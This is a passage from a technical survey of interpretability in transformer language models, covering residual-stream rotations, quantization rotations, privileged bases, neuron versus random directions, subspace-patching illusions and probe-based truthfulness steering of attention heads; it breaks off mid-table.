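Inside an attention layer, the rotation cancels at once. The queries are $(XR)(R^T W_Q^h) = X W_Q^h$, and the same holds for keys and values, so the attention patterns and the head outputs $Y_h$ keep their values. Only the last step changes, where the head contribution becomes $Y_h W_O^h R$. For the contributions $c_g$ and $c_h$ of two heads at one token,

$$(c_g R)(c_h R)^T = c_g R R^T c_h^T = c_g c_h^T$$

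Setting $g = h$ shows that lengths survive, and since lengths and dot products survive, so do angles.

If two heads contribute $(3, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$, rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes their contributions to $(2.12, 2.12)$ and $(0, 2.83)$. Their lengths are still 3 and 2.83, and their dot product is still 6. Before the rotation, both heads wrote to the first coordinate and only head 2 wrote to the second. Afterwards, only head 1 writes to the first and both write to the second. A statement such as "only head 2 writes to coordinate 2" can therefore become false even though the model's answers are identical.

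If a concept direction is rotated with the residual stream, each head still writes the same amount along it. The direction $v = (1, 0)$ becomes $vR = (0.71, 0.71)$, and heads 1 and 2 still write 3 and 2 units along it. A researcher who extracts the direction from the original model and applies it unchanged to the rotated one would get 2.12 and 0, and might conclude that head 2 has nothing to do with the concept. The query-key and value-output matrices become $R^T G_h R$ and $R^T B_h R$. Their singular vectors rotate with the stream, and their singular values stay the same.

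### Compressed models

SliceGPT makes a model narrower by rotating the residual stream so that its axes follow the directions in which the activations vary most, then deleting the coordinates that vary least. The rotation preserves the model's output exactly, so any loss in performance comes from the deletion. After a 25% cut, LLaMA-2 70B kept 96% of its performance on a set of reasoning tasks, or 99% after brief retraining. When Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the columns with the smallest norms without rotating first, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions.

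The best axes differ between layers, so the method gives each block its own rotation and inserts a matrix into the residual connection to convert from one set of axes to the next. As a result, coordinate 17 before one layer generally doesn't correspond to coordinate 17 before the next. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) generalises the idea by searching for rotations that make the weight matrices easier to compress.

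Other methods rotate the residual stream to reduce rounding error. Storing numbers in 4 bits leaves about 15 possible values, spaced evenly up to the largest magnitude in the vector. If the largest coordinate is 20 and the scale has seven steps on each side of zero, each step is 2.86, and every coordinate smaller than 1.43 in magnitude rounds to zero. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) therefore rotates the stream with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. In a model of width 4,096, this rotation spreads the 20 evenly, adding or subtracting 0.31 at each coordinate. With weights and activations in 4 bits, the perplexity of LLaMA-2 70B rose only from 3.32 to 3.79.

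QuaRot also changes what arrives at the output projection, and this matters to anyone who studies the heads of a compressed model. It first rotates the coordinates inside each head, which is harmless. Then, just before $W_O$, it applies a second Hadamard step that combines coordinates of different heads. For two heads, leaving out the rotation inside each head, the two blocks of numbers that enter $W_O$ are

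$$Z_1 = \frac{Y_1 + Y_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad Z_2 = \frac{Y_1 - Y_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the blocks of the stored output projection are $(W_O^1 + W_O^2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(W_O^1 - W_O^2)/\sqrt{2}$. Many interpretability tools record the input of $W_O$, cut it into equal slices and treat each slice as a head. Here the first slice would appear to contribute

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Y_1 W_O^1 + Y_2 W_O^2 + Y_1 W_O^2 + Y_2 W_O^1\right)$$

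The second slice has the same first two terms, but the other two have minus signs. These mixed products cancel in the sum over slices, so the sum is correct. But each slice contains only half of each real contribution, plus two mixed products that no head adds to the stream. With the 32 heads of LLaMA-2 7B, every slice would contain 1/32 of each real contribution and 992 mixed products. If only one head wrote information about French, the tool would find some of it in every slice, and setting a slice to zero would change the contributions of all 32 heads.

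This does not contradict the theorem that a layer's function determines its heads. QuaRot inserts an operation between the heads and the output projection, but the heads still compute separate outputs with their own attention patterns. A tool can read the heads correctly if it records their outputs before the inserted operation and undoes the mixing in the stored $W_O$.

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random. One rotates the whole residual stream. Another acts inside each head, using the same matrix for every head in a layer. Because this second rotation doesn't mix heads, slicing the input of $W_O$ still gives each head's output, but in different coordinates.

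Liu and colleagues also compared 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B. The rotated models are equivalent at full precision, but after rounding to 4 bits, the best and worst differed by 13 percentage points in average accuracy. The equivalence therefore depends on nearly exact arithmetic. If a head behaves differently in a rotated 4-bit model, the rounding may be the cause, since rotation alone cannot explain the difference.

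### Why trained models have special coordinates

Training favours some axes of the stream, although there seems to be no reason for it to do so if every rotation gives an equally good model. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates hold values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates per token. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

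Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured the kurtosis of the coordinates of a single token's vector. Kurtosis is the measure of heavy tails that explains why varimax works. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of each feature look like samples from a Gaussian, and so do the coordinates of their sum, so the kurtosis should be about 3. A vector with 1,279 standard Gaussian coordinates and one coordinate of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. A value well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. A value of 3 is weaker evidence against one, because a model could have meaningful axes whose values happen to look Gaussian.

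Liu and colleagues measured the kurtosis of activations in LLaMA-2 7B. It was far above 3, exceeding 200 in many layers, and a random rotation of the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes. One was LayerNorm, whose mean and gains both depend on the axes. They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, and the heavy tails remained, if anything slightly heavier. Another was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss far less than training it from a different random start did.

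They also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, the layers shared one set of axes and the stream between them used another. The vectors in the stream had a kurtosis of 3, but they had heavy tails once the model rotated them back into the layers' axes. In the other, each read from or write to the stream had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one. A transformer therefore doesn't need special coordinates to learn well, and heavy tails become pronounced only when many layers share the same axes during training.

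This left the optimizer as the most likely cause. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides the update of each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 0.1)$. Adam's first step has the same size in both coordinates, along $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(2.05, 2.19)$. Adam's first step is again along $(1, 1)$ in the new axes, but this is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original axes. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the coordinates used for the weights, even when the model and data are the same. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps in proportion to the gradient, would move in the same direction in both cases.

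Elhage and colleagues had only ruled out the alternatives and did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Researchers later compared optimizers directly by training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed at the Gaussian value throughout with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the absence of outliers was not due to a shorter run. This is strong evidence for Adam's role in that model, but it does not explain how Adam produces the outliers, and the model is much smaller than those in which they cause the most trouble.

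Like SGD, the newer optimizer Muon does not single out axes of the residual stream. It takes the singular value decomposition $U \Sigma V^T$ of a gradient matrix and steps along $U V^T$. If the stream is rotated by $R$, the gradient of a matrix that writes to the stream becomes $U \Sigma V^T R$ and the step becomes $U V^T R$, so the update rotates with the weights. But developers usually apply Muon only to the matrices inside the layers and train the embeddings with Adam, which can still single out axes there.

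Even under SGD, two models that compute the same function can diverge when trained further. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) proves that no standard optimizer, including SGD and AdamW, keeps two models equivalent when they differ by scaling up one matrix in a pair, such as queries and keys, and scaling down the other to compensate. In a test on a model with 124 million parameters, Kim rescaled such pairs halfway through training and then resumed. The loss barely changed at the restart, but the final perplexity was 3.78 higher than without the rescaling. Rebalancing the scales of the paired matrices brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the control.

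Special coordinates in the residual stream reflect how the model was trained. Rotation turns the large value at an outlier coordinate into a component of the same length along a new direction, so we can no longer identify it by its original coordinate. A finding that a head writes to an outlier coordinate holds in every rotated copy if we restate it as a finding about a direction.

### A measurement that depends on the axes

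A score can depend on the choice of axes even if its definition doesn't mention individual coordinates. Karasan (2026) found an example in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*. The example is parallel analysis, a method from factor analysis for deciding how many components in a dataset are real. The method computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure the variance along each principal component. It then shuffles each column of the data separately, which destroys the correlations, and computes the eigenvalues again. A component counts as real if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from shuffled copies of the data.

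Rotation leaves the real eigenvalues unchanged, but it changes the shuffled ones. Shuffling keeps the variance of each column and removes the covariances, so the average shuffled covariance matrix is just the diagonal of the original. Suppose that a dataset has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. The eigenvalues are 4 and 1 both before and after shuffling, apart from sampling noise, so the method finds no component. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrix is

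$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are still 4 and 1, but the shuffled data now have a variance of 2.5 in each coordinate. The first component's eigenvalue of 4 exceeds 2.5, so the method counts that component as real.

Karasan tested how much this matters in five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The method counted the components in a text passage's internal vectors and used a score based on them to indicate whether the passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Karasan rotated each model in five ways and confirmed that its answers to test prompts stayed the same. The rotations for Pythia-1B, which uses LayerNorm, kept the mean direction.

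The cleanest test only centred the data before the analysis. In that test, rotation changed the number of components in 1,141 of 1,200 contexts, although the eigenvalues of the real data were the same to within rounding error. The full method also rescales every coordinate to the same variance. With the full method, in the median comparison between an original and a rotated model, the number of components changed in 79% of contexts and the final decision about the evidence changed in 26%. Without rotation, repeating the analysis with different random shuffles changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the decisions.

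The changes in the counts were mostly small, with a median change of 2 against a typical count of 39. In the full method, 5,025 of 7,500 comparisons gave a lower count after rotation and 1,238 gave a higher one. Karasan links the decrease to these rotations' tendency to spread variance evenly over the coordinates. This fits poorly with the paper's own theory, in which an even spread makes components easier to detect, as in the example. The rescaling step is a more likely cause. In the original axes, it shrinks the outlier coordinates, but a rotation spreads the outliers over all coordinates, so the step can no longer shrink them separately.

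A different way of shuffling would not solve the problem. Karasan proves that no reference built only from the data can keep the distribution of every coordinate, rotate with the data and still remove the correlations. A procedure that keeps the distribution along each axis, whichever way the axes point, keeps the distribution along every direction. Those distributions together determine the whole dataset, including its correlations. The proof covers models that allow all rotations; for LayerNorm, Karasan constructs a separate example.

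Scores based only on lengths and dot products avoid this problem. Two such scores changed by less than one part in ten million under rotation. They distinguished passages with and without the evidence about as well as the original score did, with median AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the original. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study did not examine heads, but a head score can fail in the same way if it standardises coordinates, shuffles them or counts how many are large.

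### Comparing separately trained models

Rotating a trained model by hand shows how two models can differ internally and still compute the same function. Two studies from 2026 test whether separate training runs actually differ in this way. McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that they do, and that the rotation between runs is effectively random. The evidence comes from nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and from a 104,000-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets.

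McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia run and applied it to the others. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations worse than predicting the average activation would have. McCann then used a batch of activations to find the rotation that best maps one run's residual stream onto another's. After this correction, the same autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations also looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, while a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give about 32.00. They were hardly closer to a reordering of the coordinates than random rotations would be, although a few outlier coordinates among 512 would barely affect that comparison.

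Good reconstruction is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the bracket model, the autoencoder recovered 94% to 98% of the variance even in Gaussian noise with matching averages and covariances. A rotation could therefore achieve much of the improvement just by lining up the directions of large variance. When McCann compared individual features, the correlations between their activity in two Pythia runs rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, well short of a match.

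Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run and compared the directions in their dictionaries without rotating anything. The average cosine between a direction and its best match was above 0.9 in most layers. If the runs differed by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.2. McCann explains this by saying that the dictionaries match across runs while the encoders do not, but a rotation of the stream should affect both. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random directions and kept most of them, in which case the match would be weak evidence about the models.

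The weights do not match either. McCann searched for a combination of rotations, head reorderings and changes of coordinates inside heads that would turn one bracket model into another, but the remaining differences were more than 250 times the limit set in advance. After the best alignment, McCann used one run to predict how much damage removing each head or MLP would cause in another. The correlation between predicted and actual damage was only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the models performed the task almost identically. This variation between runs is a more serious problem for the claim that a particular head carries a concept than rotation, which any researcher can undo.

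*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares smaller parts of the stream. Three one-layer transformers of width 64 learned to predict a sequence that moves at random between four states. In each model, keeping only a particular three-dimensional subspace preserved accuracy, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The subspaces of different models were nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of 0.02 to 0.04. This is no more than the overlap expected between random three-dimensional subspaces, which is about $3/64 = 0.047$. After the best linear change of coordinates, however, the contents of the subspaces had a correlation of about 0.99. The eigenvalues of the fitted dynamics also matched those of the process that generated the data.

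The comparison allowed stretching and skewing as well as rotation, so it does not show that the models differ only by a rotation. Schiffman's next experiment shows that some models differ by more than a rotation. Three transformers learned to add numbers modulo 53, which they can do by representing numbers as angles on circles. Any of 26 circle frequencies will work, and the three models used different ones. No rotation of the stream turns one frequency into another, because the activations repeat in different patterns as the inputs change.

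Schiffman also studied six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb, and reversing the component along it reversed the choice. The models' streams differ in width, so their coordinates do not correspond, but the directions can be compared because Schiffman identifies them by their effect on the verb. This result concerns the stream as a whole and does not show which heads write the direction in each model.

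## Neurons compared with random directions

When we rotate a model's residual stream, the first matrix of each MLP undoes the rotation, so every neuron keeps its activation. Head outputs keep their values too, but a separate change of weights can give a head output entirely different coordinates. Neurons mostly can't be changed this way, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. A claim that neuron 1,000 responds to French is therefore well defined in a way that a claim about coordinate 17 of a head output is not. Experiments since 2013 have given conflicting answers about whether claims like this about neurons are often true.

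### What the nonlinearity allows

Let $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ be the first and second matrices of an MLP without biases, and let $\sigma$ be the nonlinear function. For a token's vector $x$, the hidden layer and the output are

$$h = \sigma(x W_{in}), \qquad y = h W_{out}$$

Without $\sigma$, we could insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ without changing the output, as we can inside a head. With $\sigma$, this can change the output. For example, ReLU turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

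Other nonlinear functions prevent mixing for the same reason. A new neuron that mixes two old ones would have to satisfy

$$\sigma(a z_1 + b z_2) = c\,\sigma(z_1) + d\,\sigma(z_2)$$

for all inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$. On the right, the effect of changing $z_1$ never depends on $z_2$. On the left it does, unless $a$ or $b$ is zero or $\sigma$ is a straight line. We can always reorder the neurons, and the choice of $\sigma$ determines what else we can do.

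We can multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the network's output. An activation of 5 is therefore not inherently stronger than an activation of 0.5 in another neuron. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons has no other symmetries, provided that no two neurons switch on at the same boundary. The condition matters because a pair of opposite neurons can pass its input through unchanged, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. Two such pairs can act as a small linear layer, which we can rotate. Deeper ReLU networks can have further hidden symmetries.

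GPT-2 and BERT use GELU, defined as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. Rescaling neurons changes the function the layer computes, since doubling an input of 1 more than doubles the activation, from 0.84 to 1.95. Only reordering the neurons preserves the function, apart from special cases such as pairs with opposite inputs $z$ and $-z$, whose activations differ by $z$, as they do with ReLU.

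The Llama models use SwiGLU, which computes each activation as a product of two numbers:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(x W_{gate}) \odot (x W_{up}), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Because of SiLU, we can't rescale the gate weights without changing the model's output, but we can multiply a neuron's weights in $W_{up}$ by any nonzero number if we divide its output weights by the same number. The number can be negative, so even the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is a convention. If a neuron has activation 3 on plural nouns and −2 on French verbs, the same neuron in an equivalent model has activation −3 on plural nouns and 2 on French verbs.

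### Random directions in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and found the test images that activated each neuron most. Then they chose random directions in the same layer and found the images whose activations had the largest dot product with each direction. Both methods produced groups of similar images. For example, the digits found for one neuron had a round lower stroke, and those found for one random direction had a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a network trained on photographs, gave similar results.

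The evidence was a visual impression of the most strongly activating images, without a count or a score. If a layer places similar images close together, the top images for almost any direction will resemble one another. The top images also can't show how the direction responds to the rest of the data.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well neurons matched concepts instead of judging by eye. They assembled images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of 1,197 concepts, including objects, materials and colours. For every neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions, and compared the regions above the threshold with the labelled regions. The score for each concept is the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either region. A neuron counted as a detector if its best score exceeded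 0.04. This cutoff is lenient, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share 8 pixels ($8/192 = 0.042$).

The main experiment used 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that had a detector, then applied a random rotation to the activations and counted again. The count fell by 80%. When they applied the rotation in small steps, the count declined as the angle grew. The rotated activations contain the same information, because the next layer can undo the rotation. If concepts had been equally easy to find in every direction, the count should have stayed about the same.

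A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in a second network as well. For most concepts, the best single neuron also matched the concept better than the best direction after rotation did. The top images for one rotated direction consistently showed heads, but the direction matched heads less well over the whole dataset. This probably explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference.

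The rotation experiment is good evidence that training aligned some concepts with neurons in these networks. But it compares neurons only with random directions, and a method that searches for good directions might find better ones than the neurons.

### Why one neuron can carry several concepts

The nonlinearity fixes the axes, but it doesn't require the network to place one concept on each. Suppose that a layer with two neurons has to represent three concepts that rarely occur together. French gives the activations $(1, 0)$, colours give $(0, 1)$ and music gives $(1, 1)$. The next layer can separate them with three ReLU neurons:

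$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$$

The first direction is active only for French, the second only for colours and the third only for music. The first original neuron responds to both French and music, and reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot separate the two. When French and colours occur together, the network wrongly detects music, but this matters little if it seldom happens.

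Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron that can respond to terms related to addition, fragments of Slavic languages and coupons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In samples of 100 each, the features were significantly easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers also compared a random set of features with the neurons whose activity correlated best with them and found almost no resemblance in meaning, so the features were not just copies of individual neurons.

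### Neurons in language-model circuits

A neuron that is hard to describe can still be a good unit for explaining what a model does. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B that was enough to preserve this preference.

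The search used 300 pairs of sentences per task that differed in the number of the subject. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the model's preference. Rescaling a neuron doesn't affect this product, because the activation and the gradient change by inverse factors. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, replaced all other activations with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. If $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, the faithfulness of a circuit is

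$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything averaged})}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit fully preserves the preference. They also averaged out the circuit alone, which should remove the preference if nothing important is missing from the circuit.

In a model with 458,752 neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from coordinates of the MLP's output, $h W_{out}$, had to be about 100 times larger. Earlier studies had often used these output coordinates to represent "neurons", which made neurons look worse than they are. Sparse autoencoder circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits when the gradient was calculated with the standard method, integrated gradients. The difference disappeared with RelP, which takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model where attention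 patterns and other nonlinear factors are held constant. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the hidden layer does better than the output because its nonlinearity gives it a privileged basis. That is plausible, but the hidden layer is also wider, with 14,336 neurons per layer against 4,096 output coordinates. The output coordinates also aren't random directions, since training gives a few of them unusually large values. A cleaner test would be to rotate the hidden activations, as Bau and colleagues did, and search for circuits among the rotated coordinates.

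These results don't contradict the finding that features are easier to interpret than neurons. A few hundred neurons may be enough to control subject-verb agreement even if each also has unrelated functions, because tests of agreement don't measure those functions. One neuron in the agreement circuit has a positive activation at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and a negative activation on plural words in German and Ukrainian. Both cases involve plurals, and which one gets the positive sign is a convention.

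The researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of the other groups also altered the top answer as expected, except for the group labelled "state". Across 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron in the "say a capital" group usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is strong evidence that one neuron can have a specific role, but weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose the 23 by their descriptions. They also acknowledge that the full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

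Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. The resulting circuits often contained neurons that matched natural concepts, but sparser models were less capable at a given size.

### Directions that the output matrix erases

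The hidden layer of an MLP is usually wider than the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, $W_{out}$ maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so it erases at least 2,304 dimensions. If $n$ is an erased direction, then $n W_{out} = 0$, so adding any amount of $n$ to the activations does not affect the rest of the network. A probe can still read a concept from such a direction with perfect accuracy.

An output projection erases a direction if it maps that direction to zero. The output of a single head normally has no erased directions, because different head outputs make different contributions to the residual stream. A single neuron also writes something unless its row of $W_{out}$ is zero, so the erased directions in an MLP's hidden layer are normally combinations of neurons. A probe trained on the whole hidden layer may therefore find a direction that $W_{out}$ erases. This is not normally a risk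 for a probe trained on one head's output, although later layers may still ignore what the head writes.

### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention seems to avoid this problem, since changing an erased direction has no effect. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can also mislead. They studied subspace patching, which takes the activations $h$ from one text and replaces only the component along a unit vector $v$ with its value $h'$ from another text:

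$$h_{new} = h + \left((h' - h)\, v^T\right) v$$

Their smallest example has three hidden neurons and no nonlinearity. For an input $x$, the activations are $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is $x$. The first neuron carries the input, but its output weight is zero. The second has a nonzero output weight but its activation is always zero, so only the third passes the input to the output.

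Patching along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves out the third neuron. If the inputs are 1 and 5, the activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the activations for input 1. The new activations are $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The patch carries the difference from the erased neuron to the inactive one, which creates a route the network never uses by itself.

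They found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model has to name the recipient, Mary, in a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk. They used distributed alignment search, which learns directions by gradient descent, to look for a direction that would make the model behave as if the names had come in the opposite order. They searched the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream after it.

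| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its erased part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part ignored by the heads that copy the name | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

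Replacing the whole hidden layer slightly increased the correct name's lead, but replacing only one direction in it cut the lead by almost half. Removing the erased part of the direction eliminated most of this effect. The erased part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest did, so a probe could have found the information there. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is the clearest sign that a patch can succeed even if the layer has not learned the concept.

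Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test of removing the erased part can also reject a correct explanation. They apply it to the third neuron of the small example, $(0, 0, 1)$. Removing the erased part changes this direction to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

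This result depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula requires a length of 1, while $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has a length of 0.45. Once we rescale it, the output is 5, so the third neuron passes the test. A footnote in the reply wrongly predicts that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction passes too, because the output weights preserve only one direction, so the small example cannot show whether the test works. In a larger layer, suppose that the activations for two texts differ only along $v$, so that $h' - h = \delta v$, and let $v_r$ be $v$ without its erased part. The rescaled patch changes the output by

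$$\left(\delta v\, \frac{v_r^T}{\lVert v_r \rVert}\right) \frac{v_r}{\lVert v_r \rVert}\, W_{out} = \delta\, v_r W_{out} = \delta\, v W_{out}$$

which is the same as before. The test therefore doesn't reject a direction that accounts for the whole difference. Wu and colleagues are right that real activations usually differ along many directions, including erased ones, so a useful direction may still lose some of its effect.

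Wu and colleagues also regard the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves over 90% of the examples. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share such a task, so three components with an effect of this size could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues reached 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP in their own search. Both sides therefore doubt that this MLP normally supplies the order of the names. They disagree about whether to call the learned direction an illusion or, as Wu and colleagues prefer, a fact about the geometry of the activations.

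Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. To change a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so each direction may only produce one particular answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, had a larger effect than replacing the whole stream. The paper compares learned interventions with replacing the whole state at the same place. Patching can thus exaggerate the importance of a real direction.

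Even patching a single neuron can create combinations of activations that don't occur in the unmodified model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats it as subspace patching along the neuron's axis. Suppose two neurons both have activation 2 on French text and 0 on English text, and write opposite vectors $u$ and $-u$. Together they add nothing to the residual stream. Copying only the first neuron's activation from a French text into an English one makes the pair add $2u$, and the model may start to write French. The neuron is well defined and the effect is real, but the pair never adds $2u$ in the unmodified model.

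## Truthfulness heads found by probes in LLaMA

Researchers who look for concepts in attention heads often work with the head output, whose coordinates are arbitrary. The standard example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), a method for making language models answer more truthfully. It trains probes to find heads that carry information about truth, then shifts those heads' outputs while the model generates text. Many later steering methods have adopted one or both steps.

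### How the method works

The experiments used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head output contains 128 numbers. The method treats all 1,024 heads alike at first:

1. Run the model on every question followed by one of its answers, and record each head output at the last token, before the output projection.
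2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and measure its accuracy on answers held out from training.
3. Keep the 48 heads with the highest accuracy.
4. For each of these heads, choose a unit vector $\theta_h$ and compute $\sigma_h$, the standard deviation of the head outputs along it.
5. While the model writes an answer, replace the head output $y_h$ at each new token with $y_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for every head.

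The best probe classified 83.3% of the held-out answers correctly. The intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues also compared several choices of the direction $\theta_h$ in LLaMA-7B. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by declining to answer. The score was 30.5% without an intervention and 31.2% with random directions. Using the probe's weights as the direction raised it to 34.8%. Using the difference between the average head outputs for true and false answers, a vector that was not trained to classify anything, raised it to 42.3%.

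Shifting only the selected heads worked better than shifting all of them, and stronger shifts helped only up to a point. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), increasing either the number of heads or the strength of a related intervention in LLaMA2-7B-Chat made the answers more truthful but less informative. This similarity is to be expected, since each additional head adds another vector to the residual stream. Using more heads at the same $\alpha$ therefore partly strengthens the intervention, so a fair comparison of head selections has to control for its total strength.

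### Chosen heads, random heads and whole layers

Ranking heads by probe accuracy was still common in 2026. *IDEEA* (2026) justifies it by observing that many probes are right only about half the time, so steering their heads would add noise without changing the intended behaviour. This is a reason to avoid heads where probes can't detect the concept, but it doesn't show that steering works best at the heads where probes are most accurate.

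Other ways of ranking heads often work better. *REAL* (2025) kept the mean-difference directions and again used 48 heads, but chose them differently. In Llama2-7B-Chat, the new selection raised the share of truthful answers from the original selection's 54.6% to 77.6%, and the share of informative answers from 6.2% to 27.6%.

*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) ranks heads by their contributions. The last matrix of a language model has one vector for each word or word piece the model can output. For sentiment, the method takes the vectors for words such as "terrible" and "wonderful" and tests how well a combination of a few of them reproduces a head's contributions. A change of coordinates inside the head does not affect the ranking, because the method uses contributions rather than head outputs.

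They then shifted activations by a difference of means, either in whole layers or in selected heads. In each model, the two head rankings selected the same number of heads, between 36 and 44. The rate of toxic answers was:

| Model | No steering | Whole layers | Heads ranked by probes | Heads ranked by what they write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
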